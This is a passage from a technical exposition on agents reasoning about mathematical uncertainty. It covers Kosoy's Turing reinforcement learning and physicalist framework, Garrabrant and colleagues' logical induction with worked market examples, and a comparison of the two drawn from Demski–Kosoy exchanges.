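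In Kosoy's example, the agent avoids this by using its computer when it has nothing else to do. It runs $P_1$ and $P_2$ on the same inputs, compares the results, and learns a third hypothesis, $M$, that the two programs agree. $M$ is as complex as $H_2$, since it has to describe $P_2$, but the evidence for it comes from the computer. If each comparison takes a minute, about 5,000 of them take three and a half days. Once the agent has learned $M$ and $H_1$, it can answer each day's question by running $P_2$.

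The agent could also learn $M$ before it learned anything about the environment. It would then need only the 50 days of observation for $H_1$, after which it could reply in time. In Demski's chess example, $H_1$ corresponds to the rules of the game and $M$ to what a player discovers by working out their consequences.

Kosoy drew a general requirement for learning agents from this story. Given any purely mathematical hypothesis $M$ and any hypothesis $H$ about the physical world, the agent should learn to exploit the two together once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of $M$ and enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$. The agent still needs as much evidence overall as it would to learn $H_2$, because "$H_1$ and $M$" is equally complex as a single hypothesis, but it can get most of that evidence from mathematical samples, which are easier to obtain.

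### Which steps have proofs

One step in the example follows directly from the definitions. $H_1$ allows only possibilities in which the right answer is the output of $P_1$. $M$ allows only computational universes in which $P_1$ and $P_2$ have the same output. Any possibility that both allow is one in which the right answer is the output of $P_2$, so

$$H_1 \cap M \subseteq H_2.$$

For every policy, the conjunction guarantees at least as good a result as $H_2$, because the worst case over a subset can't be worse than the worst case over the full set.

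Kosoy argued for the other steps informally. She expected the agent to learn $H_1$ from few observations because $H_1$ is simple, and to learn $M$ if it has plenty of spare computing time. She also expected general theorems about learning with incomplete hypotheses to imply that Turing reinforcement learning does better than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same resources. In 2019, she called the idea half-baked and said she hadn't worked out the details. She thought one could plausibly make the general requirement about $M$ and $H$ rigorous.

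Researchers usually state such theorems as bounds on *regret*, which is how much more an agent loses than it would have with the best policy for its environment. A paper with Appel as first author extends a very general theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents. According to *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which introduces the paper, the new bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. The new bounds apply to infra-Bayesian learning in general, and do not by themselves establish Kosoy's requirement for agents with a computer.

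For the comparisons to support $M$, the agent must also choose the test inputs at random. If it chose them by a fixed rule, the adversary could have the programs agree on exactly those inputs and differ on all others. Kosoy made this point in later notes on learning in the physicalist framework. With random tests, two programs that differ on 1% of the inputs would agree on all 500 test inputs with probability $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 1%.

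Even random tests cover only inputs on which the agent can run $P_1$. The agent may later need $P_2$ for inputs so large that nobody could run $P_1$ on them, and agreement on small inputs does not guarantee agreement there. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies forecasts of long computations based on shorter ones, and finds that even an optimal forecaster's average regret may never approach zero.

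The agent also has to find $P_2$. About 5,000 comparisons may be enough to single out the right program among all programs of up to 5,000 bits, but there are about $2^{5000}$ of those, too many for any computer to test one by one. Kosoy's requirement is about the number of samples and doesn't account for the computation this search takes. An agent could do the search only if its hypotheses had enough structure for it to find good candidates without testing them all.

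Learning from a computer has one clear advantage over learning from the world, where an agent may face what learning theorists call traps, which are moves with irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In one, a certain first move leads to the lowest possible loss forever and any other first move leads to the highest possible loss forever. In the other, it is the reverse. No policy has low regret in both, since the agent gets no second try. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

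An agent that runs a program can normally still run another, so a wrong guess about mathematics wastes only time. Kosoy has concluded that agents can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe, because of traps, but can learn hypotheses about computable mathematics if they have ample computing resources. The conclusion about mathematics holds only if agents can ignore the side effects of running programs. A physicalist agent can't always ignore them, because its losses may depend on which programs run.

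### The computer in the physicalist framework

Kosoy and Appel also give their physicalist agent a computer. They describe it with a relation $C$ between computational universes and *destinies*, which are complete records of the agent's actions and observations. A destiny $d$ is consistent with a computational universe $y$ only if the outputs that the computer reports in $d$ match those that $y$ assigns. They don't specify anything else about how the computer works.

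This relation implies that repeated runs agree, so that rule no longer needs to be stated separately. A computational universe assigns exactly one output to each program, so a destiny in which the computer returns 0 for $r$ on Monday and 1 on Tuesday is inconsistent with every computational universe.

Kosoy and Appel build the relation into their fair counterfactuals because an agent can learn from its computer only if it can trust the computer. But this has an odd effect if the computer sometimes makes mistakes.

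Suppose that running the program adds no loss, that each report is wrong with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and that a wrong answer loses 1. An agent that runs the program once and repeats the report has an expected loss of 0.1. If it runs the program three times and goes with the majority, it is wrong only if at least two reports are wrong, which has a probability of $3 \cdot 0.1^2 \cdot 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. But a history that contains a wrong report is inconsistent with $y$, so the adversary, rather than the policy, determines what the agent does there, and it picks the wrong answer. All three reports are right with a probability of 0.729, so the majority policy has a score of 0.271. The agent therefore prefers a single run, although three runs would give it a much lower expected loss.

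An agent can avoid this problem if its hypotheses treat an unreliable machine as an ordinary physical object, like the screen that matches a program's output with probability 0.99. The machine's reports are then observations like any others, and the relation $C$ applies only to a computer that the agent trusts completely.

### Turing laws

Kosoy and Appel extend their check on agents with a fixed boundary to agents that also have a computer. They divide the programs into two groups. The first is the agent's own source code run on every history, so a list of outputs for this group is a policy $\pi$. The second is the programs that don't involve the agent, and $z$ denotes a list of their outputs.

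An ordinary environment gives a probability distribution over destinies for each policy. A *Turing environment* gives a joint distribution over destinies and lists $z$. It assigns a weight $w(d,z)$ to every pair, and the distribution for $\pi$ consists of the weights of all pairs in which the agent's actions in $d$ are the ones that $\pi$ prescribes. For each policy, these weights must add up to 1. They must also satisfy

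$$\sum_z \max_\pi \sum_{d \text{ follows } \pi} w(d,z) \le 1.$$

The inner sum is the probability of $z$ if the agent follows $\pi$. For any one policy, these probabilities add up to 1. If two policies gave some $z$ different probabilities, taking the maximum for each $z$ would push the total above 1. So the probability of each $z$ is the same under every policy. This formalizes Kosoy and Appel's assumption that the other programs don't depend on what the agent does.

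A *Turing law*, the infra-Bayesian counterpart, starts from a set of Turing environments and assigns each policy the convex set generated by their distributions under that policy. To turn a Turing law into a physicalist hypothesis, Kosoy and Appel use the destinies as physical states and make the agent totally uncertain about its own policy.

They then prove that the physicalist score of every policy, with fair counterfactuals, equals its ordinary worst-case expected loss under the Turing law. The result requires that the computer's reports in the law always match the programs' outputs, and that the agent is selfish, meaning its losses depend only on its own actions and observations. In the run-or-guess example, we can meet the second condition by having the environment tell the agent afterwards whether its answer was right. The physicalist scores are then the same as in the table, with 1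 for always guessing 0 and 0.1 for running the program first.

The result holds even if the agent has exact probabilities for the outputs of the other programs, although this makes those programs count as running whether or not anything computes them. Kosoy and Appel show that the bridge transform lies between two extremes. In one, the physical world contains the outputs of all the programs in the second group, and in the other, it contains none of them. In both cases, the agent's own code runs on exactly the histories that occur in the destiny. A selfish agent's loss depends only on those histories, so whether the other programs run does not affect its loss.

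The assumption about the other programs excludes agents that run themselves. Suppose an agent's real life ends with a loss of 0.6, but it also uses its computer to run its own code on an imaginary life that ends with a loss of 0. Both lives count as experienced. In the original version of the framework, the loss of a selfish agent with several copies is the loss of the copy that does best, so the physicalist loss is 0. The ordinary loss is still 0.6, because an agent with a fixed boundary cares only about what crosses it. An agent that minimizes the physicalist loss would therefore have a strong incentive to use its computing time on pleasant simulations of itself.

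### What physicalism adds

In the 2022 interview, Filan asked Kosoy whether physicalism would improve our understanding of logical uncertainty. Kosoy said that physicalism starts from Turing reinforcement learning and uses that theory's account of logical uncertainty without adding to it.

She gave a similar answer about self-improvement. An agent that can reason about programs can already reason about what would happen if it built a smarter agent, so Turing reinforcement learning is enough for a first investigation. She thought physicalism becomes necessary for problems about the prior, such as the translation rules between physics and observations, the inferences an agent can draw from its own existence, and dealings between agents in separate universes.

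The Turing law result supports Kosoy's view for selfish agents. But physicalism restricts the beliefs that other agents can usefully hold about programs. In the run-or-guess example, even odds and total uncertainty lead to the same choice.

Suppose an agent wants a certain program to run. It loses 1 if the physical world contains nothing about the program's output. It can make sure the program runs, but then it loses 0.1. The program has a hundred possible outputs, and nothing else in the world depends on it. If the agent is totally uncertain about the output, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1, so running the program is better. If it considers all hundred outputs equally likely, the bridge transform allows a mass of at most 0.01 on the case in which the output is completely open. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of only 0.01, so the agent doesn't run the program, even though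 it wants the program to run.

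## Logical induction

An agent in Turing reinforcement learning finds out about programs by running them. A logical inductor instead receives a growing list of theorems, and each day it revises the single probability it assigns to each sentence of a formal language. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in *Logical Induction*. They wanted a reasoner that gives a high probability to a claim long before anyone proves it.

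"Logical Induction" lists seventeen requirements for good reasoning about logical facts, most of them from earlier work. Its algorithm was designed to meet two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. The paper then proves that the algorithm meets ten more.

### Prices, theorems and traders

The theory treats beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share of a sentence $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives $\phi$ a probability of 0.75 on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi) = 0.75$, it must buy or sell shares of $\phi$ at 75 cents that day. A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.

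The theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on day $n$ and never removes any. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A *plausible world* on day $n$ is any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of logical words like "and" and "not". Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, and the process rules them out only as it outputs more theorems.

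A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares, which may depend on all prices up to and including today's. For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of an unproved conjecture at 98 cents. These trades cost \$2.47 in total. A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$.

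Let $T_i$ be the trade on day $i$, including the money paid or received, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. A trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader's possible losses then never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit.

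Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is \$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, every share is worth \$1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader is \$5 ahead on day 10 and \$50 ahead on day 100. The trader therefore exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose the process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but can never settle $\phi$ or $\psi$ individually. A trader that buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents spends \$5. In every plausible world, at least one of the two sets of shares pays \$10, so the trader is at least \$5 ahead.

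The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The criterion is weaker than a ban on every Dutch book, which would cover even those that only a bookmaker with unlimited computing power could find. It forbids only unlimited gains by efficient strategies, so a trader may still make a limited profit from the reasoner's mistakes. The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

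### A market with one sentence

The proof of the main theorem constructs an algorithm that sets each day's prices by anticipating the trades. For example, suppose a market has one sentence $\phi$ and one trader, who buys $T(p)$ shares of $\phi$ at price $p$. The theory requires the size of a trade to change continuously with prices, so let $T(p)$ be 1 when $p$ is 0.4 or below, 0 when $p$ is 0.6 or above, and $(0.6 - p)/0.2$ in between.

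The algorithm needs a price at which this trader can't make a profit. To show that one exists, we raise the price by the number of shares that the trader would buy at that price and cut off the result at 0 and 1:

$$\text{fix}(p) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big).$$

At a price of 0.58, the trader buys 0.1 shares, so the price moves to 0.68. At 0.3, it buys a full share, and the price moves to 1. At 0.65, it buys nothing, and the price does not change. The unchanged prices, called fixed points, are those from 0.6 to 1. The trader therefore forces the price up to at least 0.6, even if it has no information about $\phi$.

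A market with many sentences has a list of prices, one for each sentence. The adjustment is continuous and keeps every price between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list unchanged. At such a fixed point, a trader buys only shares that cost \$1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

Fixed points may not exist if traders react to prices in sudden jumps. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above trades at every price. If the trader has to change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

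Brouwer's theorem doesn't say where the fixed point is, and the prices there may be irrational numbers. So the algorithm tries finite lists of rational prices, one after another, until it finds one at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. This search always ends, because the trader's gain changes continuously with prices and can't be above zero at the fixed point. In the market with one sentence, the trader gains $(1 - p)\,T(p)$ if $\phi$ is true, which gives these limits:

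| Day | Largest gain allowed | Lowest price the search accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0.50 | 0.426 |
| 5 | \$0.031 | 0.585 |
| 10 | \$0.00098 | 0.5995 |

The gains allowed over all days add up to less than \$1, so the trader can't exploit the market.

A second trader sells no shares of $\phi$ at prices of 0.5 or below, one share at 0.7 or above, and $(p - 0.5)/0.2$ shares in between. With both traders, the only fixed point is 0.55, where the first buys a quarter of a share and the second sells a quarter. If the algorithm doubles the buyer's trades, the fixed point moves to about 0.567. The price is a compromise between the traders, weighted by how much each can trade.

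### Combining all the traders

The full algorithm applies the same price search to a single "trading firm" that combines every efficiently computable trader. It builds the firm in three steps:

1. It lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, it runs each program for at most the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the corresponding trader does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list, and trader number $k$ starts trading on day $k$.
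2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on. A copy with a budget of $b$ dollars reduces any trade that could take its losses beyond $b$ in some plausible world. It stops for good if the original trader would have lost $b$ or more in a plausible world on an earlier day.
3. It multiplies the trades of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up the results.

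In the two-trader market, a quarter of a share at 55 cents costs the buyer 13.75 cents a day. A copy of the buyer with a \$1 budget can afford seven such purchases and part of an eighth before it has to stop. If nothing else has changed, the seller then keeps the price at 0.5 or below. But if the process proves $\phi$ before the money runs out, the buyer's shares are worth \$1 each and the buyer has more to spend. Copies with larger budgets last longer, but each additional dollar of budget halves a copy's weight.

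Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. With them, the firm's total losses can't exceed

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2$$

dollars. If any trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too, and the firm's gains then have no limit either. But the price search keeps the firm's total gains below \$1, so no trader exploits the market.

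These figures also limit each copy's gains. If trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ gains $G$ dollars, the firm gains at least $2^{-k-b}G - 2$. Since the firm's gains stay below \$1, $G$ must be less than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$. For the hundredth trader with a \$1 budget, this limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. Even if a trader late on the list has noticed a real pattern, it could therefore profit from the same mistake for an extremely long time before the proof guarantees that the prices change.

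### What logical inductors learn

The theorems in *Logical Induction* hold for every logical inductor. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market that lacks the property being proved.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, earning at least 20 cents per cycle without ever holding more than one share.

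The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. They give every theorem a probability of 1, every disprovable sentence a probability of 0, and every sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such an undecided sentence sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, and would own an unlimited number of shares for less than \$1. Since some plausible world always makes the sentence true, the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

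The limiting prices agree with everything the theory proves, which is a weaker requirement than agreeing with everything that is true. As Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues require agreement only with what is provable, a formula can define the probabilities, but no computer can calculate them. A logical inductor's limiting prices are therefore uncomputable, although its daily prices are computable.

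Limiting probabilities are little use to a reasoner who needs an answer by a deadline. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears, and it would eventually be right about every theorem. The more important results about logical induction concern *timely* learning, which means learning to give the $n$th sentence of a sequence the right probability by day $n$.

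Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but takes extremely long to run, and no general proof of this exists. For each input $n$, the sentence "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and it is a theorem because running the program would prove it. A logical inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the proof would take billions of days to arrive. If the price kept falling below 0.99, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect a dollar. The same result holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long their proofs are.

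Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input $n$ add up to nearly 1 by day $n$ for large $n$, although the inductor may still be uncertain which one is true. Similar results hold for inequalities between weighted sums of truth values, as long as the inequalities are quick to write down. Suppose there are infinitely many triples of programs $p$, $q$ and $r$, where $r$ is always the exclusive or of $p$ and $q$. If the inductor gives both "$p$ prints 1" and "$q$ prints 1" a probability of 0.9, its probability for "$r$ prints 1" must come close to the range from 0 to 0.2. If it gives both a probability of 0.5, the relation allows any probability for "$r$ prints 1".

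### Frequencies and the digits of π

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% probability turn out to be true. Logical inductors have this property in a limited sense. Suppose an inductor keeps giving prices near 0.8 to sentences in an efficiently computable sequence, all of which the theory can prove or disprove. The proportion of true sentences among them then keeps returning to values near 0.8, and if it converges, it converges to about 0.8.

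The proportion of true sentences may fail to converge even when the probabilities are reasonable. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if a certain distant digit of π is even and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the tenth group is true, a billion sentences in a row will be true, and the reasoner will look badly calibrated. Logical inductors do better with feedback. Their average error goes to zero on any subsequence in which an efficient program can find out whether earlier sentences were true before the inductor assigns a probability to the next one.

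*Logical Induction* states its result about digits of π for positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits there. A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency 1/10 if one in ten is true in the long run, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method could select, even a method that uses the market's own prices. If the sentences "the digit of π at the $n$th of these positions is a 7" are pseudorandom in this sense, an inductor's price for the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 0.1. If the price were repeatedly 8 cents, a trader could buy shares at those times and earn an average of 2 cents on each.

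The theorem is conditional on these digits being pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. It also describes only temporary beliefs, because the probability assigned to each sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1, after the deductive process has determined the digit.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

A theory that can describe computer programs can also describe the program that sets the prices, so sentences such as "the price of $\phi$ on day 100 is above 0.7" have prices too. Logical inductors learn to price such statements about their current beliefs correctly, except when the price of $\phi$ is very close to the threshold in the statement.

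This exception keeps them out of paradox. For example, in one sequence the $n$th sentence is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price is clearly below 80 cents, the sentence is true and the share is worth \$1, so traders buy; if the price is clearly above, the share is worthless, so traders sell. The price on day $n$ therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will be on.

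Inductors also come to trust their future beliefs. An inductor's current probability for a sentence approaches the probability it expects to give that sentence on a later day. Roughly speaking, if an inductor conditions on later giving a claim a probability above 95%, its conditional probability for the claim should be at least 95%. The exact theorem slightly blurs the 95% threshold, because an inductor should not trust its future self about paradoxical sentences.

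A logical inductor can also learn to trust the theory it uses. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, an inductor for Peano arithmetic gives a probability near 1 by day $n$ to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than $f(n)$ symbols. But its limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency. Logical inductors therefore fail the requirement that a reasoner who sees every instance of a general law confirmed should become certain of the law. No computable method can meet this requirement while also being coherent in the limit.

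Similarly, if an efficient program can list an infinite sequence of programs that never halt, the inductor learns to expect that the $n$th one will not halt within $f(n)$ steps. The inductor never becomes certain that a particular program runs forever if the theory can't prove it.

### Guarantees without deadlines

None of these theorems specifies the day by which an inductor will have learned a pattern. "Timely" means that, for any margin of error, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ is within that margin for all $n$ beyond some point, and that point can be arbitrarily late. No computable function could give a deadline for every theorem. Suppose one did, so that the price of any theorem was certain to stay above $1 - \varepsilon$ after a day that we could calculate from the sentence and $\varepsilon$. We could then decide whether any sentence $\phi$ is provable by running two searches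 at once:

- The first looks for a proof of $\phi$.
- The second looks for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price of $\phi$ is at most $1 - \varepsilon$.

If $\phi$ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory that can describe all computations, so there is no such function.

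Another theorem shows that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. For example, we could set every price to 0 on each of the first billion days. The criterion therefore places no limit on the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. Even if the digits of π are pseudorandom, the result about them does not determine what probability an inductor gives on any given day to the $10^{100}$th digit being a 7.

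Each day's calculation in the paper's algorithm is also enormous. The algorithm tests lists of prices until one passes, and testing a list may require checking up to $2^m$ ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the $m$ sentences traded that day. The running time also depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and price lists, which *Logical Induction* leaves unspecified. Garrabrant and his co-authors did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable explanation of the data. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but it inspired practical methods that combine the forecasts of many experts.

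### Variations and later work

Polynomial time is only one possible limit on traders. If traders' running time is limited to a multiple of $n^2$, the inductor can run faster but need not learn as many patterns. With more powerful traders, it learns more but runs more slowly. The existence proof needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list the theorems.

If we replace a logical inductor's prices with its conditional probabilities given a sentence $\psi$, we get a logical inductor for the original theory with $\psi$ added. We can also add a new axiom every day, as long as an efficient program can list the axioms. So we can turn an inductor for pure logic into one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

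The same technique lets an inductor learn from observations. Suppose we add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one binary observation. In the limit, the inductor's probability for any finite string of observations is at least a constant times the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives it. A single set of probabilities can then cover uncertainty about both the world and mathematics.

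*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter 2017 presentation by the same group, calls logical induction a partial solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as an answer to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The survey introduces the problem with FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program whose code it can read, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign an intermediate probability to an unproved claim about the opponent.

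FairBot has a rule for choosing an action based on what it can prove, which the basic theory of logical induction lacks. A logical inductor has no goals or losses, and it doesn't choose which sentences to work on. An agent that urgently needed the output of one program could not direct the inductor's effort to that question, and would have to wait while the traders dealt with everything else.

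## Logical induction and the physicalist treatment compared

Suppose a computer has printed the first million digits of π, and about a tenth of them are sevens. Someone offers an agent a ticket that pays \$1 if the trillionth digit is a 7. The agent's computer would need a year to reach that digit, and the offer ends tonight, so the agent has to decide what the ticket is worth without computing the digit.

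### An expensive digit

A logical inductor buys and sells the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is a 7" at a single price. The natural price is ten cents, and traders can push the price towards it. One trader buys the ticket for any digit whenever it costs less than 9 cents. The deductive process soon settles the digits that are easy to compute, so this trader gains at least a cent per ticket on average. As its budget grows, it can push up the prices of tickets for digits that are hard to compute. Another trader buys only tickets for digits beyond the first million, all of which it treats as sevens. None of those tickets has been settled, so the results for the easy digits don't reduce this trader's budget. Its effect on the current price depends on its place in the algorithm's list and on how much of its budget is left.

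The digits that are easy to compute therefore don't determine the price by themselves. The theorem in *Logical Induction* resolves this by assuming that the digits that are hard to compute are pseudorandom too, and it doesn't bound how long the price takes to get close to 10 cents.

An agent in the physicalist framework, or in Turing reinforcement learning, has beliefs about the program that prints the digit. What it would pay depends on its hypotheses:

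| Belief about the digit being a 7 | Buys for less than | Sells for more than |
|---|---|---|
| Probability exactly 0.1 | \$0.10 | \$0.10 |
| Probability between 0.09 and 0.11 | \$0.09 | \$0.11 |
| Weight 0.8 on exactly 0.1, weight 0.2 on total uncertainty | \$0.08 | \$0.28 |
| Total uncertainty | \$0 | \$1 |

In the row with two weights, a buyer values the ticket at $0.8 \cdot 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 0.08$ dollars, because total uncertainty allows the probability that the digit is 7 to be 0. A seller expects to pay out $0.8 \cdot 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.28$ dollars, because total uncertainty also allows that probability to be 1.

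An infra-Bayesian agent's expected loss is guaranteed to be no greater than the figure it computed if the true distribution is in its set. The trillionth digit already has a value, so the true distribution puts all its mass on that value. Of the sets in the table, only total uncertainty contains such a distribution. With that set, the agent is guaranteed not to lose money, but only because it refuses every reasonable trade.

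A narrower belief has a guarantee if someone draws the digit's position at random. The probability of a 7 is then the proportion of sevens among the positions that could be drawn, which the agent can estimate by computing the digits at a random sample of them. But the first million digits are not a random sample of the first trillion, so both theories must assume that the hard-to-compute digits resemble the easy ones. Logical induction makes this assumption a condition of the theorem, and the infra-Bayesian treatment makes it part of the prior. A sharp forecast has a further drawback in the physicalist framework, because the program then counts as running.

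### Five differences

| | Logical induction | Physicalist treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of beliefs | Sentences of a formal language | Outputs of programs, together with physical states |
| Form of beliefs | One price per sentence, which changes daily | Weighted hypotheses, each a convex set |
| Standard | No efficient trader makes unlimited gains | Low loss in action |
| Logical consistency | Enforced as theorems arrive | Holds only where a hypothesis includes it |
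| Results at finite times | No deadline for any particular price | Exact scores in finite cases, and regret bounds for short lists of hypotheses |

A formal language can express more about mathematics than a list of outputs can. For example, a logical inductor assigns a price to the sentence "this program never halts", while no computational universe records whether a program halts. The physicalist framework, however, can use physical states to represent which programs the world depends on, and the basic theory of logical induction has no way to do this.

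A single price also cannot represent some kinds of ignorance. In the exclusive-or example, an inductor that prices "$p$ prints 1" and "$q$ prints 1" at 50 cents each must also assign one price to "$r$ prints 1", although the relation allows any price. A convex set of distributions can allow every probability from 0 to 1.

The difference in standards affects what an agent learns under each theory. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski pointed out that a logical inductor learns every pattern that an efficient trader can use, whether or not the pattern matters to anyone. An infra-Bayesian agent, by his description, learns only the most useful of the hypotheses that hold. Kosoy's requirement for Turing reinforcement learning would reduce this difference, because the agent would have to combine a mathematical hypothesis with a physical one. But nobody has proved that an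 agent can meet this requirement in general.

Suppose two programs compute the trillionth digit by different formulas. A logical inductor learns to bring the prices of such pairs together, often long before it has a proof for a given pair. An infra-Bayesian agent has to start with a hypothesis that the formulas agree and find support for it by running both programs on digits that take less computation.

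Infra-Bayesian learning theory has the advantage at finite times, at least in simple cases. Kosoy gave Demski the example of an agent with a finite list of hypotheses and a life divided into separate rounds, with nothing carried over between them. The agent can treat each hypothesis like an arm of a slot machine, picking one each round and following the best policy for it. If each round's loss is between 0 and 1, the standard Exp3 algorithm keeps the agent's total expected loss after $T$ rounds within about $2.63\sqrt{TK \ln K}$ of the loss from always picking the best of $K$ hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and a million rounds, this is about 12,600, or less than 0.013 per round. No comparable figure exists for a logical inductor's prices. But the Exp3 bound doesn't extend to the agent Kosoy has in mind, which considers a vast number of hypotheses and also chooses which programs to run.

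### Changing one's mind without an observation

Demski and Kosoy argued about these differences in 2019 and again in the spring of 2021. Kosoy and Appel had not yet published the physicalist framework, so both exchanges concern infra-Bayesianism and Turing reinforcement learning.

In orthodox Bayesian theory, an agent changes its beliefs only by observing something and conditioning on it. *Radical probabilism* is the view that beliefs can also change rationally without an observation, as long as the changes are coherent. Coherence requires, for example, that an agent's current expectation of a quantity equal what it expects its later expectation to be. Demski's example of such a change is a person who sleeps on a question and wakes up with a firmer opinion, without having learned anything she could name. A logical inductor's prices can change in this way, as traders detect patterns in theorems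 that have been available for some time. Demski thought that radical probabilism and infra-Bayesianism extend the theory of rationality in separate directions, and that a complete theory should include both extensions.

Kosoy replied that Turing reinforcement learning already covers radical probabilism. A radical change of belief is equivalent to an ordinary update on secret evidence, and in her theory the secret evidence comes from computations. For example, suppose a ferry will sail tomorrow if and only if a slow program $p$ prints 1, and the agent gives this a probability of 0.5. The agent has a fast program $q$ that matches $p$ with probability 0.8, whatever $p$ prints. It runs $q$, which prints 1, and its probability that the ferry will sail rises to 0.8. Someone who saw only the agent's beliefs about the ferry would see them change without any news from the harbour, but the agent has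 made an ordinary update on the output of $q$.

Demski accepted that the two descriptions are equivalent, but he still wanted a general account of rational belief change that doesn't require anyone to specify the secret evidence. The logical induction criterion is such an account, since it allows any method of setting prices that efficient traders can't exploit. He also asked whether an agent in Turing reinforcement learning could imitate any agent that combined radical probabilism with infra-Bayesianism, by running the other agent as a program and trusting its output. Kosoy was fairly sure it could. She added that an agent with only opaque hypotheses of this kind would need too much evidence and computing time, so its hypotheses should also have some visible structure.

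This leaves little disagreement about which changes of belief are rational. Kosoy's account works well for an artificial agent whose designers know which computations it runs. It is less useful for the person who slept on her question, because nobody can identify the program that produced her new opinion or estimate how reliable that program is.

### Traders who can't trade

Kosoy's main objection to logical induction is that it judges beliefs by whether traders can exploit them. She asked why anyone should care about such exploitation if the agent's environment doesn't allow those trades. In her view, "epistemic rationality is subservient to instrumental rationality", so the requirements on beliefs should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals.

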